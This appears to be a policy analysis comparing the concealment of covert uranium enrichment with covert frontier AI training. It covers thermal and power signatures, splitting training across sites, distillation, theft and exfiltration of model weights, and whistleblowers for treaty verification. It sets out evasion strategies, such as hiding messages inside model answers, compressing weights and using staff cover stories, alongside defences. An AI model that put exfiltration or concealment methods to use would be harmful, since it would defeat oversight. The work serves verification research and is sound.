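As a rough rule, Bernstein wanted a plant to fill at least ten pixels of a thermal satellite image. A commercial centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity, so it would fill at most one pixel, or four in the sharper images from Landsat 7. A covert centrifuge plant would be much smaller, and its roof would be no warmer than a restaurant's.

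Large data centre sites cover more than ten Landsat 7 pixels, which is 3.6 hectares or about five football pitches. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, since the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. A few megawatts in an ordinary office building would be harder to detect. Smaller data centres are also hard to identify in photographs, because they may occupy existing buildings in cities and have no clear visual signature. The Federation of American Scientists therefore limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

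### How much AI compute outsiders have located

Accounts conflict on how much of the world's AI compute these methods have missed. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 US sites in it held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI rounded this share to 15%, which means the database lacked about 85% of the compute. TechSpot reversed the finding, reporting that obscure, hidden facilities accounted for roughly 15%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the figure correctly.

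The share of the world's AI compute covered by Epoch AI's data has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave it as 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and by 3 December Epoch AI put it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Outsiders using public sources have therefore probably located a little under half of the total.

The chips that Epoch AI hasn't located are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also knows which companies own most of the chips it hasn't located.

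The 46% figure is a poor guide to how often such a search would find a covert site. Researchers start much of their discovery work from company announcements, news stories and other databases, and often search satellite images only once they know the county. A covert project would provide none of these leads. Intelligence agencies, however, have better satellites and can intercept communications or recruit informants.

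### Why centrifuges are easier to bury

Iran could put Fordow inside a mountain partly because centrifuges need little cooling. According to Iran Watch, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges required about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres). At 160 W per square metre, the hall would give off about half a megawatt of heat.

A data centre with 500,000 H100e would give off at least 425 MW of heat. Cooling it with river water that warms by 10 °C would take about 10 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a small river. Evaporative cooling would instead use about 15,000 tonnes of water a day, and the vapour might be visible from above. With the same 10 °C warming, a plant that enriches uranium for one bomb a year needs about 0.7 litres of water a second, which a garden hose can supply.

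Burying a data centre hides the building but not the heat, which still has to reach the air or a body of water. Wasil and colleagues list underground sites that pump their heat into a large body of water, and data centres inside power plants, as ways a government might escape detection. These options limit a large covert project to places with plenty of water or power, such as a hydroelectric dam. Inspectors would have fewer places to search than they do for centrifuges, which can go almost anywhere.

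Money is less of an obstacle than heat. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $12 billion is for construction and the rest for servers and networks. A 425 MW project would therefore cost about $16 billion, including $5 billion for construction. If building underground doubled the construction cost, which is only a guess, the extra $5 billion would be about 250 times the total cost of Kemp's centrifuge plant, but it would add less than a third to the cost of the AI project, which a rich government might accept.

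Burying the project with 3,000 Blackwell chips looks much more feasible. It would use 6 MW, which is about 12 times the estimate for Fordow but far less than a large diffusion plant used. Whether a government can bury an AI project therefore depends mostly on how close to the frontier it wants to be.

### Less efficient chips give off more heat

Export controls raise this part of the concealment penalty, because a government that can't buy the best chips needs more power for the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW. That is 2.1 kW per H100e, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2 uses. With chips like Horinger's, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 1,050 MW, slightly more than the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database, instead of 425 MW.

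The real gap may be somewhat smaller. The Horinger figures rest partly on estimates of the cooling equipment, and H100e measures peak performance, which chips rarely reach. ChinaTalk compared usable performance, which depends heavily on how fast a chip's memory can supply data. It roughly calculated that a 400 MW data centre would get about half as much usable compute from Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as from Nvidia's GB200 racks. One CloudMatrix system draws about 600 kW, four times as much as an Nvidia rack, and delivers about twice the performance.

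With Nvidia's H200, an older chip that the US government had recently allowed companies to sell to China, the same data centre would get about 90% as much computing power as with the GB200. Access to even a previous generation of Nvidia chips would therefore remove most of the extra heat.

A covert project can reduce its heat by paying more for its chips. A government that bought smuggled Nvidia chips would pay the black-market premium but need less than half the power it would need with domestic chips. For a project with 500,000 H100e, the difference would be about 600 MW. But smugglers would have to deliver an amount equal to most of what Epoch AI thinks they had moved to China by the end of 2025.

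A given amount of compute also needs less power over time. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. These records have grown about 3.3× and 2.3× a year, so compute per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4× a year.

Better training methods further reduce the power needed. If the compute needed for a given model falls 6× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and chips become 1.4× more energy-efficient a year, the power needed falls more than 8× a year. A run that takes 425 MW today would take about 50 MW in a year and 6 MW in two years.

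Over roughly two decades, replacing diffusion with centrifuges cut the power needed to enrich uranium about 50-fold, which made secret plants practical. At the rates above, the power needed to train a given AI model falls by the same factor in less than two years. Inspectors who rely on heat would then have little time before training an old model became as easy to hide as a small factory. A project that has to match the frontier would not become easier to hide in this way.

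### Splitting an enrichment plant

A government could spread a project over several smaller sites instead of hiding one large one. Uranium enrichment is easy to divide because operators group centrifuges into cascades, sets of connected machines that pass the gas from one to the next, and each cascade can run by itself. Two halls with ten cascades each do the same separative work in a year as one hall with twenty.

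The halls could also do different stages of the work. One plant might enrich natural uranium to 5% and send it to another that enriches it to weapon grade. By Holdren's figures, it takes 19.7 kg of the 5% uranium to produce one kilogram at 93%, so the second plant would need just under 500 kg for each bomb. One truck could carry that. The second plant would do less than a third of the total separative work, so it could be smaller than the first.

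Iran's situation after the US strikes of June 2025 shows how small such a site could be. Holdren calculates that with about 200 centrifuges (1% of its earlier number) and a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60%, Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for three bombs in about four and a half months. At Fordow's spacing, 200 centrifuges would fit in an area smaller than a tennis court. Iran may have more than 200 in storage. The IAEA has not monitored its centrifuge production since early 2021, and Iran Watch points out that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at its declared sites, it would have over 1,300 unused advanced machines.

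Centrifuges work just as well when a plant is split across several halls. But each extra hall needs its own guards, staff and equipment, and every shipment between halls risks detection.

### Splitting a training run

AI chips lose some efficiency when they are split across sites, because they have to exchange data while they train. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on a different batch of data and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The groups then average their results so that they all start the next step with the same model, which means that a delay in one group holds up the others.

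Sites that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data. If the model has a trillion weights, stored as two bytes each, and a training step takes ten seconds, each site would have to send and receive 2 terabytes every ten seconds. That takes a connection of about 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Dedicated long-distance fibre can carry that, but a secret project would have to lease or lay it. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, a single exchange would take more than four hours.

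Low-communication training reduces traffic by having sites exchange results less often. Google DeepMind researchers published a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average the changes they have made. In tests, eight groups of chips exchanged results once every 500 steps and did as well as ordinary training, though the models were small. With the same interval, the imaginary model above would need about 3 gigabits per second, which a good business connection can carry, instead of 1.6 terabits.

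Splitting training this way loses some efficiency, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them recovers only part of the work. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Chips also sit idle while the sites communicate. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines across three continents. The chips were computing 83 to 96% of the time, depending on how far apart the machines were.

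Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The most powerful models of 2024 took around 10²⁵, according to Wasil and colleagues, which is more than 150 times as much. Others have since trained larger models over the internet. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but that their compute was growing about 20× a year, compared with 5× at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years.

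Those projects had few chips and relied on volunteers or rented machines, so their size reflects what small organisations could gather, not the limits of the method. A government with 500,000 H100e could connect a few large sites by dedicated fibre. In 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run of this kind, split across about a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres, though it expected companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Companies have little reason to split training until one place can't supply enough power, whereas a covert project would have a reason from the start.

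If splitting a run across sites reduced its output by 15%, a government that wanted the equivalent of 425 MW at one site would need 500 MW in total and about 18% more chips. For a state already short of chips, the extra chips may be the greatest burden.

### Total power or power per site

A project's visibility in satellite images depends on how much power each site uses. A 425 MW project is conspicuous in one place, but if it were divided into 43 sites of about 10 MW, each would be far below the size at which the Federation of American Scientists expects clear visual signatures. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute that its database misses.

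More sites also mean more chances of discovery. In an invented example, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a single large site, and a 5% chance of finding each of the 43 small sites that could replace it, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one small site is then 1 − 0.95⁴³, or about 89%, so splitting the project barely helps to hide it. If the chance for each small site is 1%, the total falls to 35%. In this example, splitting lowers the chance of discovery only if each small site is less than about a seventeenth as likely to be found as the large one.

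Inspectors who find one small site also learn less than they would from a large one. A 10 MW data centre looks like thousands of ordinary ones, and nothing about it shows that it is linked to 42 others. Inspectors would have to notice its regular exchanges with other sites or hear about them from someone involved. By contrast, particles left in a small centrifuge hall can expose a weapons programme.

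A hidden project's total power use matters if someone can compare the country's electricity supply with its known uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring energy use with devices on the grid or with grid data obtained by espionage. They note that economists have used gaps between China's reported economic growth and its energy use to argue that China exaggerated the growth. They also warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

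How large a hidden project must be to show up in national electricity use depends on the country. A project that draws 425 MW all year uses about 3.7 TWh. That is about 0.04% of the roughly 10,000 TWh China uses each year, much less than the error in any outside estimate, whether the chips are at one site or fifty. In North Korea, which generates roughly 25 TWh a year, the same project would take about 15% of the supply, and splitting it across many sites would not reduce the shortage. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year would take about 0.001% of North Korea's supply.

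## A product that can be copied

A covert project has to hide heat and power only while its machines run. A nuclear programme may have to hide them for decades, because each bomb needs about 25 kg of uranium-235. An AI project needs one successful training run, after which copying the weights costs almost nothing and the chips can go back to ordinary work.

Because a trained model can be copied, hiding is much cheaper for a government that wants one model and will use it sparingly. Copying helps much less if the government wants to run the model on a large scale or keep improving it, because both take a lot of chips for years.

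### How long the secret has to last

Suppose a covert centrifuge plant produces enough uranium for one bomb a year, and its government wants ten bombs. If the risk of discovery is 5% a year, the chance of discovery within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An AI project that took 20 months to build a data centre, as Huawei did at Horinger, and three months to train a model would have to stay hidden for 23 months, which at the same yearly risk gives a chance of discovery of about 9%. If the government trained the model in a data centre everyone already knew about, it would have to hide only the three months of training, and the chance would be about 1%.

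Assuming the same yearly risk of detection for both projects understates the AI project's risk, because a large data centre is easier to spot than a centrifuge hall. But the AI project lasts only 23 months, so its yearly risk would have to reach 23% before it became as likely to be found as the ten-year nuclear project.

A nuclear project can also be detected for longer after it ends, because uranium particles remain in the closed plant. Training leaves no such residue, though former staff can still reveal either project.

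All this assumes that the government stops after one model, but frontier developers keep releasing new ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Anthropic's releases of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days apart. By 3 December 2026 a third version, Fable 5.2, led the field. Companies often make a new version by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch, but that takes chips too, as do the experiments they run beforehand. A covert project trying to keep pace would have to hide its work almost continuously, like a state building a nuclear arsenal.

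### Detecting a model in time

The IAEA aims for "timely detection", which means discovering that nuclear material is missing before a state could have made it into a weapon. According to agency guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US think tank, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert the material. To be cautious, the agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

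In practice, the IAEA's detection goals only loosely match conversion times. It aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium metal within one month, although conversion takes only seven to ten days. So even with nuclear material, a fast cheater could finish before the next inspection.

For a model, the equivalent of conversion is loading the weights onto chips and starting the software. This takes hours at most, so by the IAEA's standard any detection after training ends is too late. Inspectors would have to detect the run while it was under way, or the purchases and construction before it.

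The six Chinese models with traces of Blackwell chips each took an estimated two to three months to train. If inspectors visited a data centre once a year on a random date, they would have about a 21% chance of arriving during a 75-day run. If they visited at a random time each quarter, they would still miss some runs. With monthly visits, at least one would always fall during the run, but the inspectors would also have to recognise it.

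Another option is to make large training runs impractical on the chips that inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the data that can pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The owner could still use the chips for inference, because a model's answers to users would fit within the limit, but the much larger exchanges needed to train across many groups would not. The limit would not affect chips that inspectors don't know about.

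Late detection is also less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and the IAEA could check the uranium against the country's records. A government caught with a forbidden model could delete it in front of inspectors, but nobody could prove that there was no other copy, since the file would fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on controlling the chips that could run the model.

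### Running a model takes chips too

One copy of a large model needs little hardware or power. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Tunguz, 2026), or 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so two servers could hold the model. They would draw about 32 kW, roughly as much as a centrifuge plant that produces enough uranium for one bomb a year.

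Two servers can handle only a limited number of users, though. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of its own service, when about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips processed 776 billion tokens, or about 430 million per chip. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the count includes what users typed as well as the answers.

Commercial services handle far more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, was serving over 40 trillion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's rate, this would take about 93,000 chips, which would draw about 80 MW if they were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. This estimate is rough because newer chips and software handle more tokens per chip, while larger models need more computation for each token.

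The same rate gives a rough estimate of what a covert project would need to run AI agents. The table assumes that each agent uses 50 million tokens a day, mostly to reread its own earlier work.

| Agents | Tokens a day | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 billion | 120 | 0.1 MW |
| 100,000 | 5 trillion | 12,000 | 10 MW |
| 10 million | 500 trillion | 1.2 million | 1,000 MW |

A government could run a thousand agents in an ordinary office building to look for flaws in a rival's computer systems, but automating a large part of its economy in secret would take as much power as the largest AI data centre in the world. The middle row is probably the most worrying for inspectors, because a hundred thousand agents could do a great deal of research on a 10 MW site, which is too small to stand out in satellite images.

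Large-scale use is also easier to spread across sites than training. Copies of a model don't need to exchange data with each other, so ten million agents could work from a hundred 10 MW sites with hardly any loss of speed. If the same data centres run lawful models too, power use won't show which model is running.

Inference has a footprint, but inspectors could use it only if they already accounted for most of a country's chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that AI needs specialised chips for deployment as well as development, so rules about chips can cover both. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that governments can split training across sites with little loss.

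### Starting from an open model

Unlike enriched uranium, an open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone, so a government may not need a secret training run. It would then have to hide only what it does with the model.

Raschka measured how far open models trail the best proprietary ones, whose owners keep the weights private. For each open model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score on an index that combines many tests, and counted the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

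Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. For skill at attacking and defending computer systems, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the gap in the title. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from those whose questions are secret:

| Measure | Months behind |
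|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | 3 |
| Raschka, best US open model | 6 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Barry, cyber skills | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 |

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too short. He also notes that companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier.

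As long as companies keep releasing open models, hidden training gives a government at most a few months' lead over the models it could download. AI Frontiers argued in a 2025 commentary that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have far less reason to collect export-controlled chips. This is plausible for logistics or data analysis, but less so for hacking, where a model a few months ahead might find flaws that defenders with older models had missed.

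A treaty would probably stop companies from releasing more capable open models, but it could not recall the ones already released. A cheating government could take the last open model and train it further, which should take less compute than training one from scratch. Thousands of computers would already hold copies of that model, so having one would not be evidence of cheating.

### Learning from a rival's answers

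Distillation lets a project train a model on the outputs of another model whose weights it doesn't have. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They believe this made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's quoted figure of $5.6 million for a training run misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

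According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House memo that made much the same accusation "pure slander". The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 may explain the discrepancy.

Distillation suits a covert project because the dataset is small. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, a seventieth of the size of Kimi K3. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $250,000. The project would still have to train its own model, but it might need less compute and have fewer failed experiments.

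But distillation leaves evidence in the records of the company that sells access to the model. The agencies could list which models each Chinese firm had queried and for what skills. They advise American companies to look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A covert project that relied on a rival's model might therefore expose itself or train on corrupted data. It also could not distil a model that its rivals had built but not released.

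### Stealing the weights

A government that stole a model's weights could skip the whole training run and would need only chips to run the model. In the nearest nuclear precedent, Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, but Pakistan then spent years building and running the machines.

The documented cases so far fall short of that. In 2023, users of online message boards claimed to have a leaked copy of a language model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers. Meta said it would keep releasing its models in the same way, according to Nellis's Reuters report, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In April 2026, outsiders got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted to about 40 organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that they got in through a contractor's systems, according to Fortune (2026). The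 outsiders could use the model, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that a judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage. The evidence did not prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

There seems to be no public record of a government stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the owner of a stolen file still has the original and may never notice that it was copied. Inspectors, by contrast, should notice missing uranium the next time they weigh the stock.

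### Protecting the file

A rival that stole a covert AI project's model weights would gain the project's entire output, along with proof that the project existed. Stealing 25 kg of highly enriched uranium would give it only enough material for about one bomb, and the victim could make more.

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew on 21 security experts. It calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone, as a spy could with an idea for a better algorithm, and they are harder to move out unnoticed.

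A 2.8-terabyte file would take about six hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the site limited total uploads to one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take nearly eight years. One gigabyte is about 250 million tokens of text, far more than a few hundred staff could read in a day, so the limit need not slow their work much. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, although thieves who can compress the weights have less data to send.

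A public AI service can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, because it has to send so many answers. On the day DeepSeek measured, its service produced 168 billion tokens of answers, or about 0.7 terabytes. A covert project with few users can set a lower limit, which makes its weights harder to steal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who takes a small fraction of the weights from each of thousands of servers, so the limit has to cover the whole site.

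Attackers might also hide pieces of the weights inside a model's ordinary-looking answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a way to detect this on four models. A trusted server reruns the same requests and compares the answers. Rounding causes small differences even between uncompromised servers, so one mismatch is weak evidence. The method therefore adds up the evidence over many answers while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. Rerunning answers takes chips, which a project short of compute would rather use for other work.

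### What the security costs

Good protection takes more than upload limits. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2024 that securing weights adequately could require much more investment than companies were on course to make. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich found that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They expect private companies to underinvest, because rivals and the public bear part of the harm from a theft. They add that even high-security government systems often fail to keep foreign hackers out.

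Much of the cost is for employees and doesn't depend on the number of chips, so it is proportionally larger for small projects. A project that employed 500 guards, security engineers and vetting staff at $300,000 each would spend $150 million a year on them. That is about 1% of the $16 billion that a 425 MW data centre would cost. But 3,000 Blackwell chips might cost $210 to 255 million with their servers, so for a project of that size the same employees would cost more than half as much as the hardware every year.

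Only the extra cost of guarding the weights in secret belongs in the concealment penalty, since a company working openly also has to guard its weights. A covert project saves some money because it has no customers to serve and thieves may not know that it exists. But it can't hire foreign specialists to test its defences or join the schemes that Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend for sharing reports of attacks. If it cuts its computers off from the internet, its researchers will probably work more slowly, and in a race that delay could hurt it more than the expense of guards.

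The risk of theft also limits how far a government can hide a model by spreading copies across many sites. Dividing ten million agents among a hundred sites would make them harder to see from above, but each site would hold a complete copy of the weights and need its own protection. A government that feared theft more than detection would keep the model in a few well-guarded buildings, where its power use would be easier to notice.

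## People, secrecy and the cost of being caught

Every guard or engineer who helps protect a covert project learns that there is something to protect. The project can reduce the risk that one of them talks by hiring few people and telling each one little, but both measures slow the work. Centrifuge plants and AI projects share this problem, so nuclear history should be a better guide to it than to heat or materials.

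### How secrecy slows the work

Secret projects divide their staff into compartments and tell people only what their own jobs require. A defector can then reveal only part of the project, but colleagues can't catch each other's mistakes. During the Second World War, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plants didn't know what they were handling. Visiting scientists from Los Alamos found them storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, and the physicist Richard Feynman had to get the secrecy rules relaxed before he could explain the danger.

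Feynman also recalled secrecy slowing work at Los Alamos. A group of young soldiers there ran punched-card calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months. They improved their methods at the same time, and Feynman told the story decades later, so secrecy alone probably explains much less than the ninefold difference in speed.

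Compartmentalising the work would probably hurt AI training too. A fault in the data, the software or the chips often shows up only as a model that performs worse than expected, and an engineer who sees only one part of the run will take longer to find the cause.

Vetting staff delays the start of a project. If background checks took six months and nobody could work until they passed, a 23-month AI project would take about a quarter longer. The same delay would hardly matter to a nuclear programme that runs for decades.

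Recruitment is harder because few people have the skills. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. It also cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. A government that ruled out foreigners, people with close relatives abroad and anyone unwilling to disappear from public life might have very few candidates left.

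Rivals may also notice when researchers drop out of public view. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. MIRI's draft would have inspectors track where former AI researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies start their search for covert projects by listing the people likely to join one, and that they run sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters.

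A covert project also loses contact with foreign suppliers and colleagues. A buyer of smuggled chips can't easily ask the maker to repair them. Researchers on a covert AI project can't present their work abroad or ask outsiders for help, but they can still read public papers and download free software. Centrifuge builders had no public source for the details they needed, which is partly why Iran and Libya bought from the Khan network. Isolation is therefore a smaller penalty for AI projects than for nuclear ones, unless a treaty also restricts publication, as MIRI's draft would.

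### Two programmes that people exposed

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times, which published his account in October 1986. He described an underground plant that separated about 40 kg of plutonium a year, or five significant quantities. Experts who studied the evidence for the newspaper estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, several times more than most outsiders had thought.

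American scientists visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant. According to the Sunday Times, only about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter it. The secrecy held until Vanunu, one of the 150, talked, and by then Israel had probably had the bomb for nearly twenty years. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome just before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison. The exposure had few consequences for Israel, which had never joined the NPT and so had not broken its terms.

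Iran was exposed earlier in its programme. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. When IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, they found about 160 assembled centrifuges in a pilot plant and parts for about 1,000 more. Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s but had not yet enriched any uranium at Natanz.

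The group's source is unclear. Some accounts say a foreign intelligence service passed it the information, and American officials may already have known about the site. Natanz is therefore weaker evidence than Dimona of what a single insider can do.

Both programmes had run for well over a decade before the public heard about them. An AI project could finish in two years, so informants might expose it too late. But two famous cases can't show how long secrets usually last, since some leaks go straight to governments and never become public.

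### How many people have to know

According to AI Frontiers, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. A covert enrichment plant today needs far fewer people. Kemp estimated that a basic centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need a few dozen.

AI companies often list contributors in the papers that describe their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND study, counted the names for three models, and Scher and colleagues counted them for several others:

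| Model | Developer | Listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable. Scher and colleagues found 559 names for Llama 3, but companies differ in whom they credit. The lists also leave out the people who built the data centre, supplied the chips or kept the machines running, while the Manhattan Project's total includes construction workers. A fair comparison would put an AI project's headcount well above that of a small centrifuge plant and well below that of the Manhattan Project.

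What matters for secrecy is how many of these people could recognise the project as forbidden. In an invented example, each such person has a 0.1% chance a year of telling a rival government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then:

| People who know | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 33% | 86% |
| 500 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

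By this estimate, a short AI project with 200 insiders is about as likely to leak as a ten-year centrifuge project with 40. The actual odds depend on loyalty and fear, which vary far more than headcounts do. People who work together may also share reasons to stay silent.

A covert AI project with few chips may take a long time, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a joint US-Chinese system of AI controls. The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. If that is right, the ten-year column applies, and the government would have to keep its staff quiet for as long as it would in a nuclear programme.

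### Whistleblowers and interviews

The RAND study proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and still need research. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could start using human sources like these within a year.

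Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation accidentally, by contradicting a colleague or a document. The interviewee need not know that the project is illegal. For example, inspectors could show an engineer the part of a declaration that covers the engineer's work and ask whether it is accurate. The RAND study suggests doing this on a supervised computer, so that inspectors learn the answer without seeing the code.

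Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. One academic told the RAND researchers that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A government that wanted to tamper with chips undetectably would need such specialists, and inspectors could contact most of them.

A government determined to keep its staff quiet has several options. It can:

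- use only a small group of loyal, well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance
- tell most employees a cover story, so that they have nothing to report
- tap their phones and computers, which makes an ordinary anonymous tip line useless
- leave the people who know off the list of staff whom inspectors may interview, or send impostors
- punish anyone who talks, or their relatives

The RAND study has a partial answer to most of these. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that inspectors control, and every visit would last the same time, so the government couldn't tell who had revealed something. Inspectors would check whether interviewees knew what their supposed job required, and compare the staff list with publications and social media. Impostors could also reveal the deception. The interviews would be cumbersome at a firm such as TSMC, which has roughly 100,000 employees,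 so inspectors would have to choose whom to see. According to the study, a state with enough loyalty and compartmentalisation might still get all its accomplices to lie.

Cover stories are probably the hardest to counter. A training run gives off no smell or radiation that would make a technician suspicious, and replacing faulty chips is the same job whatever the chips are calculating. Workers at an enrichment plant handle uranium gas under safety rules, so even low-ranking employees know what kind of place it is.

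Evidence on what motivates informants comes mostly from companies and democracies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly sampled its cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% seem to have acted for moral reasons, often combined with other motives, and only 13% reported anonymously. Four of the 30 received death threats. People who were frightened into silence can't appear in such a sample, so it is weak evidence of how many insiders would speak up in a police state. It does suggest that a government should worry most about employees who think the project is wrong. An AI project might have more of these employees than a uranium plant did, because some may fear that superintelligence could kill everyone.

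MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely, and would ban retaliation against them. The IAEA's system has no comparable protection. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

All this works best at sites that inspectors already know. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside staff and could question them would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. A secret site would have no inspectors, so an employee would have to seek one out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whistleblower programmes useful there too, since other methods can't rule out a hidden facility of even 100,000 H100e.

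### Fewer people, more automation

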